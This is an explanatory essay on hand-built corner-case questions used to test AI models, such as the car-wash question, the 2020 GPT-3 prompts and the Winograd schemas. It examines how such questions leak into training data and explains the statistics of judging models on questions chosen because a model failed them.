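# Hand-Crafted Corner Cases as Tests of AI Models, and What Training on Them Does to the Results

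## What hand-built tests are and how test questions reach training data

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers train one in stages. The first, pretraining, adjusts the program's internal numbers so that it better predicts each next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which can complete a document but does not consistently respond to a question with an answer. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Most developers do not publish their training data. The makers of Olmo 3 publish theirs for every stage, so Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination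 Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, could search it for copies of test questions.

Researchers compare models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and a test item is one question or task together with its reference answer or grading test. The score matters mainly because researchers hope the model will do about as well on similar questions outside the set. That hope depends on held-out items, which are items kept out of the training data, because a model that has trained on an item may be recalling the answer. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close equivalents of them, in a model's training data.

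### Corner cases and challenge sets

A corner case is a test item that somebody writes by hand to make a model fail where a person would succeed. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus wrote such prompts for GPT-3 in 2020. A more recent example is from February 2026, when a Mastodon user named Kévin told four chat assistants that a car needed washing and the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, even though the car had to be at the car wash. The post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

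A challenge set is a collection of test items, handwritten or made from a template, that all target one suspected weakness. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CORE-100, a challenge set built around the weakness behind the car-wash answer. The set consists of 100 everyday choices in which an unstated condition overrules an obvious cue. Each choice has a twin that differs by a tiny edit. In one pair, the edit changes a couch to a lamp, which reverses the human raters' preference because a lamp, unlike a couch, is light enough to carry.

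Challenge sets have existed for decades, originally under the name "test suites". According to *TSNLP*, a 1996 paper, most suites of the time were built for one specific system or just listed interesting examples. Much of what circulates on social media now also fits that description. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, a 2018 survey, puts the typical size of a handmade set in the hundreds, while programs have generated sets of more than a million items. Templates give the author more control over the content, but the sentences tend to be less natural.

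Most language benchmarks sample naturally occurring text, as the survey notes, so they measure the average case and may miss many rarer phenomena. They can also reward shortcuts. If the right option in a multiple-choice test is usually the longest one, a model that prefers long options will score well without understanding the subject. A targeted question can be written so that the shortcut leads to a wrong answer. Such questions can also be short and easy to use. The car-wash question is three short sentences, and anyone with access to a chat model can ask it and judge the reply. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) began their benchmark of easy questions from failures that people had shared on X and Reddit. They required each question to have part of the appeal of those posts, which they called "Shock Value": the failure has to look absurd beside what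 the model can otherwise do.

### From a failed question to a missing ability

Readers of such posts move quickly from the absurd answer to a verdict on the machine. "Forget the Turing test if an LLM can't pass the car wash test," wrote one user whom IBM quotes in an article on the episode. *BrainBench* (2026), which offers a whole set of similar brainteasers, credits the car-wash test with showing that "a single well-designed question can expose fundamental reasoning gaps". Spelled out, the inference has three steps:

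1. The model failed this item.
2. The item stands for a class of items.
3. So the model lacks the ability that the class needs.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence, and a screenshot supplies only a little of the first.

Repeated runs are needed to judge whether a model fails, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question once and then ten more times, on behalf of Opper, a company that sells access to models. GLM-4.7 answered wrongly on the single try but correctly on six of the ten. A human baseline matters too, because a corner case is supposed to be a question that people get right. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% chose to drive. That is a clear majority, but it falls well short of Wunderlich's claim, in introducing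 the test, that the answer is something "any human instinctively knows".

Finding out whether a question represents a class takes many questions that share the suspected requirement, because any single question belongs to many classes. The car-wash question is about cars, short distances, unstated conditions and common sense. In a wider test, Li and colleagues ran 14 models on 142 scenarios with five kinds of hidden condition. The models answered 84.2% correctly on average, but 61.5% where the hidden condition was that some object had to be at the destination. Their scores on the other four kinds ranged from 81.7% to 93.3%. So the car-wash question does represent a class, but a much narrower one than "common sense".

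How a test set's items were chosen also matters. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,145 tasks with an impossible premise and kept candidates that a strong model had already failed. They say that the set exposes weaknesses but does not estimate how often the failures occur in everyday use.

The hardest conclusion to support is that a model lacks an ability, because that implies it would fail under any reasonable prompt, and a failure shows only that it failed under one. The relevant evidence comes from changing the circumstances without adding any of the knowledge that the question needs. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose to drive in Wunderlich's ten runs, or in twenty runs by Jo, who used the bare question with the distance set at 100 metres. Jo then gave the model an advisor's role, which changed nothing by itself, and had it write down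 the situation, the task, the action and the result in order. With that scheme, which contains no facts about cars, the model was right in 17 of 20 runs.

Wu and colleagues argue more generally that the models have the relevant common sense and fail to apply it. When they removed the misleading task and asked about the underlying fact, the models often answered correctly. This is weaker support than it may seem, because they probed cases in which the model had already mentioned the problem in its answer and carried on regardless. The model would be expected to know the fact in those cases.

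None of this shows that the ability is simply present, either. Li and colleagues measured how strongly seven open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download) leaned towards walking at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Their score was

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

so a positive value favours walking. They traced it once for the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop, where no car needs to come along. If the need for the car settled the matter, the car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance. In fact the two curves had much the same shape, and the car-wash curve sat lower by a roughly constant amount. The need for the car counts for something in these models. At short range it usually doesn't count for enough, and neither "has the ability" nor "lacks the ability" describes that very well.

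### Reading a later success

Months later, a newer model answers the question correctly, and people now conclude that it has gained the ability, again because they take the question to represent a whole class of problems.

Perplexity's Sonar, which was said to have passed, chose to drive on Wunderlich's single try, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food pollutes. In the ten reruns it made the same argument but concluded each time that one should walk.

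Contamination weakens a test item as evidence about a whole class of problems, because a model that has memorized the item may not be able to solve others like it. Researchers can search the training data, where it is open, or test the model on variants that change the item's wording, numbers or requirements but need the same skill.

A model can answer an unseen question correctly without having the ability it is meant to test. Li and colleagues consider a version of the car wash question in which the errand is to buy a gift card. A model that answered "drive" because the car had to be there should now answer "walk", but one that has only learned to treat driving as the safe answer will still say "drive". They write p_A for the probability that a model chooses the cautious option when the hidden condition applies and p_R for the probability when it does not, and define selectivity as S =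 p_A − p_R. A model that always says "drive" answers the original question correctly but has a selectivity of zero. On CORE-100, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option every time the condition applied, and also in 18% of the trials where it did not.

*Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities* (2024) concludes that challenge sets have "negative predictive power only", meaning that a low score reveals a gap but a high score doesn't prove a skill. The paper adds that a model trained on a challenge set has more likely learned the set's regular patterns than the phenomenon behind them. The caution about high scores seems right, but after Jo's 17 out of 20, it is harder to be confident that a low score reveals a gap.

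### Degrees of contamination, and benchmaxxing

*When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) defines three degrees of contamination. The simplest is the exact duplicate, a training example that contains a test item word for word, though the formatting may differ.

A semantic duplicate poses the same problem in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues give an example from MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks. One task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and a document in Olmo 3's training data contains a function that does this with different variable names and a different method. A search for matching strings would miss it. They count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This covers more than the paraphrases Chai and colleagues have in mind, because a more general problem can also qualify.

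The loosest degree, domain-level contamination, means training on other data from the same source as the test. If a developer trains a model on a random half of a benchmark and tests it on the other half, no test item has leaked, but the model has practised the authors' favourite formats and traps. The resulting gain may be what Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization, which extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to other benchmarks of the same skill. Scores on held-out items can therefore still overstate the model's skill.

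Benchmaxxing is optimizing a model for a benchmark without training on its test items, so a copy or paraphrase of a test item in the training data is contamination, whether or not anyone intended it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) lists the usual benchmaxxing methods as writing similar examples, tuning to the answer format, and guessing what the grader rewards. The distinction from domain-level contamination is less clear, because the same paper classifies training data from the test's distribution as benchmaxxing. It seems most useful to use "contamination" for what is in the data, which can get there by accident, and "benchmaxxing" for what a developer sets out to do. Under these definitions, a developer who writes imitations from scratch is benchmaxxing, while one who trains on leftover items from the benchmark's own pool has contaminated the test at the domain level and is also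 benchmaxxing if the aim was a better score.

### Routes into training data

Scraping is the broadest route. In a training-data summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) says that it collected data from March 2024 to July 2026 and that its crawlers may encounter most forms of publicly available online data. The car-wash question was posted publicly during that period, so it is the kind of text the crawlers collect, though this does not prove that it ended up in the training set.

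The discussion of a corner case probably matters more than the original post, which held a question and some wrong answers, because commenters explained what was wrong with those answers. Ryan Allen then turned the question into a public test repository, Opper made the full record of its runs available for download, and several research papers printed the question with its solution. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) list blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups among the common ways test questions reach training data, since these preserve a problem's structure even when the wording changes. A viral question collects such semantic duplicates without anyone planning it. Some of this text teaches the wrong answer, since most of the answers in Opper's record are "walk". Li and colleagues acknowledge that the question's fame may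 have inflated their models' scores.

A test question can also reach training data when someone uses it to test a hosted model, because the prompt goes to the company that runs the model. The terms of service and the user's settings determine whether the company may later train on the prompt, and outsiders can rarely check whether it does. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 prompts off the web, but they still have to send them to other companies' models to get a score.

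Test questions can also reach training data through datasets that a developer buys, borrows or generates. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 lists public and private datasets and synthetic data alongside material from the internet. Any of these can contain test items that the developer never meant to include. Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of logic puzzles from the ZebraLogic benchmark in the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed. Synthetic data carries an added risk because the model that generates it may have been trained on the test. The procedure for generating it is also much the same as for building a challenge set. Wu and colleagues had experts write a few seed questions and used a model to generate more from them. A developer who did this with the car-wash question to make training examples would get hundreds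 of semantic duplicates.

Finally, developers can add test items to the training data on purpose. Reddy M and Karmakar mention developers who do this to climb a leaderboard. With corner cases, the motive may be innocent, as when a company collects its model's embarrassing answers and trains on corrected ones to fix its product. Users then get better advice about car washes, but the car wash question is no longer a held-out item for that model.

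## Case histories of hand-picked questions after publication

### The GPT-3 prompts and their first retests

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, asked for access and did not get it. A colleague who had access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts for them that August. GPT-3 was a base model, so most of the prompts were short, unfinished stories for it to continue. One described a thirsty person with a bad cold who stirred a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drank it, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

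A few of these continuations appeared in a magazine article, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), which argued that GPT-3 has little grasp of the world it writes about. The full record, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), was published online and covers 157 tests, of which Marcus and Davis graded 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. The tests used only about 80 different prompts, because Summers-Stay ran nearly all of them at both temperature 0, where GPT-3 always returns the continuation it computes as most probable, and temperature 0.7, which allows some randomness.

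These numbers don't estimate how often GPT-3 fails, and the two authors themselves call them "essentially meaningless." They wrote the prompts to be hard, first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that the game continued sensibly. They kept no record of the dropped prompts, so there may have been ten or several hundred.

Whether GPT-3 passed a question could also depend on the sampling settings or small details of the prompt. In one prompt, the narrator stirs lemonade with a cigarette, which "turned out to be a bad idea because". At temperature 0, GPT-3 wrote that the butt got stuck in the glass, which counted as a success. At the other setting, the cigarette kept falling on the floor, and the story drifted to the Cremation Association of North America. A question about jury selection failed when the prompt ended with a stray space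 and passed when Summers-Stay removed it. Some of the grades are also debatable. In another prompt, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses, and GPT-3 has the diner borrow a neighbour's spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, but the prompt's own premise is also unrealistic.

Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, gave six of the failures from the magazine article to a newer version of GPT-3. It got four clearly right. Alexander gave half credit for a fifth, about a lawyer who considers wearing a bathing suit to court, and none for the sixth. On nine older prompts, which Marcus had used against GPT-2, it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly they are marked. Alexander concluded that each deficiency Marcus points to tends to disappear within a year or two, in the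 next model.

The 2020 record makes the four successes less impressive. Two of them were the cigarette prompt and one about a dining table too wide for a doorway, for which GPT-3 had proposed sawing a door in half. GPT-3 had passed both in 2020, each at the setting the magazine article did not quote. So for half of the clear improvements, a second run of the old model would have done as well as the new one.

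Davis and Marcus then reran all 80 prompts, once each, on a version called text-davinci-002. They reported in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) that it succeeded on 40 (50%, against 45% in 2020), failed on 32 and gave flawed answers on eight. They found the new continuations much less bizarre and the errors subtler, but saw only a slight improvement under strict marking. They also objected that Alexander, by retesting only failures, could detect improvement but never deterioration. Their example of deterioration was a prompt that begins "There are six frogs on a log. Two leave, but three join" and ends "The number of frogs is now". GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered 5 in 2022.

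The frog result is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Summers-Stay had run that prompt only at temperature 0, while the 2022 test ran it once, at 0.7, so a single unlucky sample could explain the wrong answer. Using the set this way is also odd, because its authors had "firmly" discouraged other researchers from measuring progress with it.

Marcus and Alexander disagreed about what the retests meant, but they agreed on more than their tone suggested. In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus conceded that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and that newer models had fixed some of the examples. Marcus still held that the models lack a causal model of the world and that anyone who tries can break them, and offered to bet that a day with GPT-4 would turn up plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander expected the same and declined the bet. Old failures can disappear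 while new ones keep turning up, so retests of old prompts could not settle the dispute. Alexander also added a rough human baseline, which the dispute had lacked. A five-year-old who heard the same questions got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3.

### Did GPT-4 learn the prompts?

In another retest in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the model answered all 15 prompts from Alexander's post correctly. Only six of these came from the 2020 set, and the other nine were the old GPT-2 prompts. The tester also began with an instruction to complete the prompts briefly, which made it clear that they were tasks, whereas the 2020 model was given only the bare story. This difference matters because Alexander had already found that GPT-3 did better on some prompts when they looked more like reasoning problems. When GPT-3 continued a first-person story about growing up in Trenton,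 it made the narrator a fluent Spanish speaker, but when the prompt asked what language someone from Trenton most likely speaks first, it answered English.

Readers of the result immediately suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on the prompts. Marcus had raised the same possibility about GPT-3 a year earlier, noting that the training sets "are kept secret, under lock and key".

GPT-4 could have been trained on the prompts, which had been online for a year by September 2021. *Dolma* (2024), a paper about an open training corpus that also gathers what other developers have disclosed, notes that most of GPT-4's data predates that month. One counter-argument was that the web mostly held GPT-3's bad continuations, so a model that had memorized them should be more likely to say that grape juice kills the drinker. But the 2020 record also contains its authors' comments, which often supply the answer,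 so a model trained on that page would have seen solutions as well as questions. Under the dining-table prompt, for instance, the comments explain that one would tip the table on its side or take off its legs.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says OpenAI also added examples from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM-8K, to improve GPT-4's mathematical ability. It advises readers to treat the GSM-8K score as lying somewhere between true transfer and tuning to the benchmark. This shows that OpenAI was willing to train on benchmark material and to disclose it, but it is not evidence that anyone trained on 15 prompts from a critic.

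On the other side, the tester reworded a couple of the prompts and reported that GPT-4 did just as well. Alexander had made a similar check in 2022, trying a conceptually similar example alongside each of the GPT-2 prompts, and concluded that OpenAI had not added Marcus's examples by hand. Both checks are the right kind of test, but the tester reworded very few prompts, and neither person published a full set of altered prompts with the answers. The tester also asked GPT-4 to list Marcus's prompts, and it did not produce the real ones. I give that little weight, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it on request.

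OpenAI trained on prompts that people typed into its website, at least for InstructGPT, the family of fine-tuned models that followed GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that their prompts came mainly from the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where users saw a recurring notice that their prompts could be used for training. They did not use data from customers who ran the models in their own products. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some prompts and ranked the models' answers to others.

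The 2020 tests probably weren't part of this collection, since they were run on GPT-3 itself and the researchers collected prompts sent to early InstructGPT models. In the 2022 rerun, however, Davis and Marcus put all 80 prompts through the Playground, on a model that Marcus describes as InstructGPT. That is well under the cap of 200 prompts per user that Ouyang and colleagues applied. If OpenAI was still collecting Playground prompts that June, it received the questions through the rerun. No public evidence shows whether any of them ended up in GPT-4's training data.

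A model that had trained on the prompts and one that had simply become more able would both answer all 15, and outsiders can't establish which explanation is right. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI withholds how it built the dataset, and Marcus complained in *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures* that "we don't know what explains its success". Rewording the prompts helps to distinguish these explanations, but less so if contractors wrote many similar examples, and only OpenAI can search the data for those.

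### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Davis had already seen a far more careful test lose its usefulness. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), by Hector Levesque, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, proposed an alternative to the Turing test, built from pairs of sentences. In the best-known pair, one sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and the other replaces "big" with "small". The program must say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Because the sentences are otherwise identical, grammar doesn't reveal the answer, and a program that always picks the first noun gets exactly one of the two right. The three also wanted the items to be "Google-proof", so that a simple count of which words occur together on the web would not reveal the answer.

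For some years this worked. At a competition in 2016, with unpublished items, the best program got 58%, and the $25,000 prize required 90%. Then language models offered a way in. One replaces the pronoun with each candidate in turn and lets the model compute which sentence is more probable:

P("… because the trophy is too big") against P("… because the suitcase is too big").

With this method, Trinh and Le reached 63.7% on the 273 public items in 2018, and GPT-2 reached 70.7% a year later. For *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi and colleagues had crowdworkers write about 44,000 problems of the same form, and a model fine-tuned on them scored 90.1% on the original items. The best model score on held-out WinoGrande problems was 79.1%, compared with 94% for people. Part of that gap was intended, because the researchers had removed problems whose word patterns gave away the answer.

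The 90% has several possible explanations. One is that the items were less Google-proof than intended. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2019), Trichelair and colleagues judged that word associations gave away the answers to 37 of the 273. Another is contamination. OpenAI found 132 of the schemas in GPT-3's training data, in a different format. But GPT-3 scored only 2.6% lower on the items without a detected overlap, so the leak seems to have raised its score only slightly.

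Elazar and colleagues, in *Back to Square One* (2021), attributed most of the progress to fine-tuning on similar problems. They gave credit only when a model solved both twins, which lowers the expected score from random guessing from 50% to 25%. Under this stricter scoring, popular models that had not been fine-tuned on such problems did no better than chance. They also showed that models could beat chance on sentences with essential parts missing, a sign that the items contained accidental clues.

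That fits the models they examined, but it fits GPT-3 less well, since GPT-3 got 88.3% of the original items right with no examples and no fine-tuning on the task, though under the older and more lenient scoring. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), a list of failures, Davis mentions also trying some Winograd schemas, "confident that GPT-3 would do well" on them. In the same months, GPT-3 failed when Davis asked it when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. Its step-by-step answer was that this would take nine months.

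In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, including Marcus and Morgenstern, accept that machines have beaten the test. They draw a lesson about surrogate tasks, that a problem people solve with common sense may also be solvable in other ways. Machines beat the test in only seven years, even though its designers, unlike the writers of the GPT-3 prompts, had thought hard about shortcuts beforehand.

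### Strawberries, rotated grids and car washes

In 2024 many people asked chat models how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The models often output "two". The usual explanation is that a language model receives text in chunks called tokens, which can be as long as a word, rather than letter by letter, so it must have learned the spelling of each chunk separately. This kind of failure reveals something about how the model processes text but little about whether it can count.

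Newer models learned to answer correctly that "strawberry" contains three r's. But in August 2025, the sociologist Kieran Healy posted a conversation in which GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, kept answering that "blueberry" contains three b's. The variant exposed a counting error after the original question had stopped doing so. This was a single conversation, and it doesn't show how models in 2026 would answer.

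Gary Smith, an economist who often writes about the failings of chatbots, proposed "90-degree tic-tac-toe", in which the players rotate the empty grid by 90 degrees before they start. This doesn't change the game. The chatbot replied that the gameplay "might remain the same", but it also discussed whether a left or a right turn was better, and recommended left for challenging expert players. Smith got the idea from a similar question about chess that Abhijit Mahabal had put to OpenAI's o1. In Mahabal's game, knights and bishops swap places, moves and finally shapes, which leaves ordinary chess, but o1 replied that the game would bring new tactics.

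Andrew Gelman (2026) retold both stories in *Retroactively Validated Hype*, and readers tried the questions on the newest models of January 2026. Gemini 3 Pro replied that a square grid looks the same after a quarter turn, and in effect requested clarification on whether the rotation happens once or after every move. When told that it happens once, it answered that the best strategy stays the same. On the chess question, GPT-5.2 identified the trick immediately when it reasoned before answering. Gemini 3 failed in its default fast mode but corrected itself in its slower mode. The outcome therefore depended partly on which mode the user picked. These were single tries with published questions, and as one reader noted, a chatbot with web access may have looked up the solution.

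The evidence about variants is much better for the car-wash question, because Li and colleagues tested this type of question systematically and found that the models they tested still often got it wrong. Those results, too, come from models that their developers have since replaced.

### The claim that companies patch failures by hand

In a talk in August 2024, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued that developers fix failures like these one question at a time, which he called a game of whack-a-mole. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT would say that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, because the familiar riddle with equal weights appeared so often in its training data. Chollet said that developers had since patched this as a special case. By his account, human contractors write better answers to questions that users have asked,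 and the company fine-tunes the model on those answers. The model then gets that particular question right, but fails again if the question is reworded or its names and numbers are changed. He estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 people do such annotation full time.

Ouyang and colleagues describe more or less this procedure, but they don't describe anyone picking out famous failures. Their prompts came from ordinary use. In one of their datasets, 45.6% of the prompts were requests to generate text and 12.4% were questions without a supplied source text. A trick question would get in if a user happened to type it while prompts were being collected.

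Claims that a model has been patched usually rest on a changed answer. Mind Matters' *Verify, Then Trust* (2025) gives the example of a riddle in which John's mother has three children, two of them named Snap and Crackle, and the model must name the third. Models used to answer "Pop", after the cereal mascots, and now they answer "John". "Clearly, programmers have put a Band-Aid" on it, the article concludes. But a better model would also answer "John", and so would one trained on text about the riddle.

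When somebody publishes a failure, Gelman expects companies to do more than patch that one answer, reasoning that Google has plenty of clever people who would rather fix the general problem. Gelman offers no evidence for this guess about engineers' motives. A reader of the post commented that developers can't correct a single answer in a model as they would an encyclopedia entry. Fine-tuning on an example also shifts the model's behaviour on other inputs, in ways that are hard to predict. This makes it difficult to separate a patch from a general improvement, because a few hundred hand-written corrections might teach the model something broader or damage answers that used to be right.

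Results on Chollet's own benchmark are some evidence that progress does not consist only of patches. ARC-AGI is a collection of small visual puzzles, each with its own rule. The organizers keep the test puzzles unpublished, so no contractor could have patched them one by one. At the time of the talk, the best general-purpose language model solved 21% of them. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved about 76%, and about 87% with much more computing power. But OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, which is contamination at the domain level, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format. Chollet still acknowledged the result as a real breakthrough.

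## What statistics says about questions chosen because a model failed them

### Regression to the mean

Suppose a model answers each of 100 prompts correctly half the time. A tester runs every prompt once, keeps the 50 or so that fail and discards the rest. When the tester reruns those failures on the same model, about 25 pass. The first results were partly luck, and the tester kept only the prompts where the model was unlucky, so it does better on them the second time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. About 25 of the discarded prompts would fail on a second run, so rerunning all 100 would again produce about 50 failures. This is why Davis and Marcus objected to retesting only the failures.

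The size of the effect depends on how much the model's answers vary from run to run. If prompt i passes with probability p_i, the share of failures that should pass on a second run is

mean of p_i(1 − p_i) ÷ mean of (1 − p_i).

With 50 prompts that pass 90% of the time and 50 that pass 10% of the time, the first run again produces about 50 failures, but only about nine of those prompts pass the second run. If the model's answers never vary, none of the failed prompts pass the second run. Running each prompt several times before selecting helps a lot in picking out the hard prompts. In the mixed set, about 41 prompts fail twice in a row, and nearly all of them are ones that pass only 10% of the time.

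For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to read a passage and write questions about it that a model would get wrong. The model was either BiDAF or one of two newer and stronger models, BERT and RoBERTa. They kept only the questions that the model failed, so its score on them was zero by construction. They then trained each model ten more times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. On average, the retrained copies of BiDAF gave exactly the right answer to 11% of the questions that the original had failed. The equivalent figures were 20% for BERT and 16% for RoBERTa.

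Under the same strict scoring, someone other than the question's writer matched the expected answer about 60% of the time. So for BERT, chance effects of a single training run account for roughly a third of the apparent gap between model and human. The rest of the gap remained after retraining, which means most of these failures were not due to chance.

### Selection against one model

Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and their errors are independent. A tester builds a challenge set from the 200 questions that A failed. A scores 0% on it and B scores about 80%. If the tester had used B's failures instead, the scores would be reversed. B's score on A's failures is the probability that B is right given that A is wrong, which depends on how much their errors overlap as well as on B's overall accuracy.

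Real models' errors overlap. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* reports that models for the image benchmark ImageNet agree in their predictions well beyond what their accuracy implies. If B also failed half of A's 200 questions, it would still score 50% to A's zero. The bias disappears only when the two models fail the same questions.

Bartolo and colleagues' data contain a natural example, because BERT and RoBERTa are nearly equal on ordinary questions. These are the shares of exactly right answers, averaged over ten training runs:

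| Questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.8% | 73.2% |
| Written to beat BERT | 24.4% | 31.3% |
| Written to beat RoBERTa | 17.3% | 16.1% |

RoBERTa clearly outperforms BERT on the questions chosen because BERT failed them. BERT scores slightly higher on the questions chosen because RoBERTa failed them, but that difference could be noise. The models compared here are retrained copies, so part of the disadvantage comes from the type of model and not just from the particular copy that the crowdworkers tested their questions on.

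The most thorough test is in Phang, Chen and colleagues' *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They filtered the easy items out of four existing benchmarks, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. For each model, they trained 64 simple classifiers on its internal representation of the text and removed every test item that at least three quarters of the classifiers got right. They repeated this until few items were left to remove, then scored separately trained copies of all 18 models on what remained.

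One of the benchmarks was MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. With the strongest model as the filter, no model scored above 45% on the remaining items, where guessing gives about 33%. So these items were hard for every model, not just for the filter. They were hardest for models that shared their pretraining with the filter, which usually fell several places in the ranking of 18 and never rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Phang and colleagues point out that some of this reshuffling is noise, because once all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few items can move a model several places.

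They found a similar pattern in ANLI, a set that people wrote by hand against particular models. RoBERTa scored markedly below chance in the two rounds written against it. They draw no firm conclusion from this, since handwritten sets had targeted only two of their models. They advise testing a wide range of models and not judging a set's difficulty by the model that helped to build it.

Choosing questions because a model failed them also picks out bad questions. Five people labelled each MNLI test item, and the benchmark's makers kept an item only if at least three agreed, so agreement could not fall below 60%. Agreement averaged 88.5% on the full set and 73.2% on the items left after the strongest filter. Some of those items may be difficult, but others may be ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer.

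Questions with wrong reference answers make up a larger share of a model's failures than of the full question set. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, and a model answers 90% of the other 950 correctly. It fails 95 sound questions and, in effect, all 50 faulty ones. The faulty questions are 5% of the original set but 34% of the failures. If the model improves to 99% on the sound questions, they are more than four fifths of its remaining failures. Anyone who collects the failures of a very good model therefore has to check the reference answers with particular care.

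Some researchers hoped to keep benchmarks hard by gathering new failures each time the models improved. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress under this scheme can stall after a few rounds.

### What six or eighty prompts can establish

Alexander's retest of GPT-3 produced four clear successes on six old failures. The exact 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 22% to 96%. A model with a true rate of 22% would get four or more right only 2.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 96% would get four or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. Everything in between is compatible with the result. The familiar shortcut,

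p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

breaks down with so few prompts and gives an upper limit of 104%.

Regression to the mean weakens the result further. If GPT-3 had a 45% chance of passing each prompt, which was its overall pass rate in 2020, an unchanged model would pass four or more of six old failures about a quarter of the time. This assumption exaggerates the role of luck, because some prompts are surely harder than others, but it shows that six retests can rule out very little.

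Perfect scores on small sets are also less informative than they look. GPT-4's 15 out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. Uniform failure is similarly limited as evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly answered "walk" in all ten of Wunderlich's car-wash runs, but a model that answered "drive" 30% of the time would still produce that result in about one of every 35 sets of ten runs.

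Even the full set of prompts is too small to show whether GPT-3's success rate changed between 2020 and 2022. GPT-3 succeeded in 71 of 157 tests in 2020 (45%) and in 40 of 80 in 2022 (50%). The difference is 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 18. If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. Detecting a real rise from 45% to 50% with 80% probability would take roughly 1,560 independent prompts in each year.

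This calculation treats all 157 tests as independent, but most of the prompts were run twice. Two runs of the same prompt tend to agree, so the 2020 figure carries less information than 157 separate prompts would, and the true interval is wider.

Comparing the years prompt by prompt would be more sensitive, because it removes the differences in difficulty between prompts, but it still would not establish an improvement. Suppose that 36 of the 80 prompts, or 45%, had passed in a single run in 2020. The net gain by 2022 is then four prompts. In the most favourable case, four prompts changed from failure to success and none changed back. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight. Some prompts did change back, such as the one about frogs on a log. The data therefore don't establish whether GPT-3 improved or stayed the same.

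All of these intervals also depend on the prompts being a random sample of some larger class. Handwritten prompts are not a random sample, and no formula covers the uncertainty from the writer's choice of which prompts to write and which to drop.

### Contamination as a mixture

Let c be the share of test items that a model has met in training. If it answers a fraction m of those correctly and a fraction p of the others, its score is

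S = (1 − c)p + cm.

If 20% of the items were exposed (c = 0.2), and the model answers 60% of the unexposed items correctly (p = 0.6) and 95% of the exposed ones (m = 0.95), its score is 0.48 + 0.19 = 67%. If the exposed items are otherwise no easier than the rest, the model would have scored 60% without the exposure, so the inflation is c(m − p), or 7 points. It would be 13 points for a weaker model with p = 0.3 and 1 point for a stronger one with p = 0.9. Contamination that affects all models equally therefore narrows the gaps between them. In this example, the strong model leads the weak one by 48 points, when the real difference is 60. If contamination affects only one of two equally good models, that model will appear to be better.

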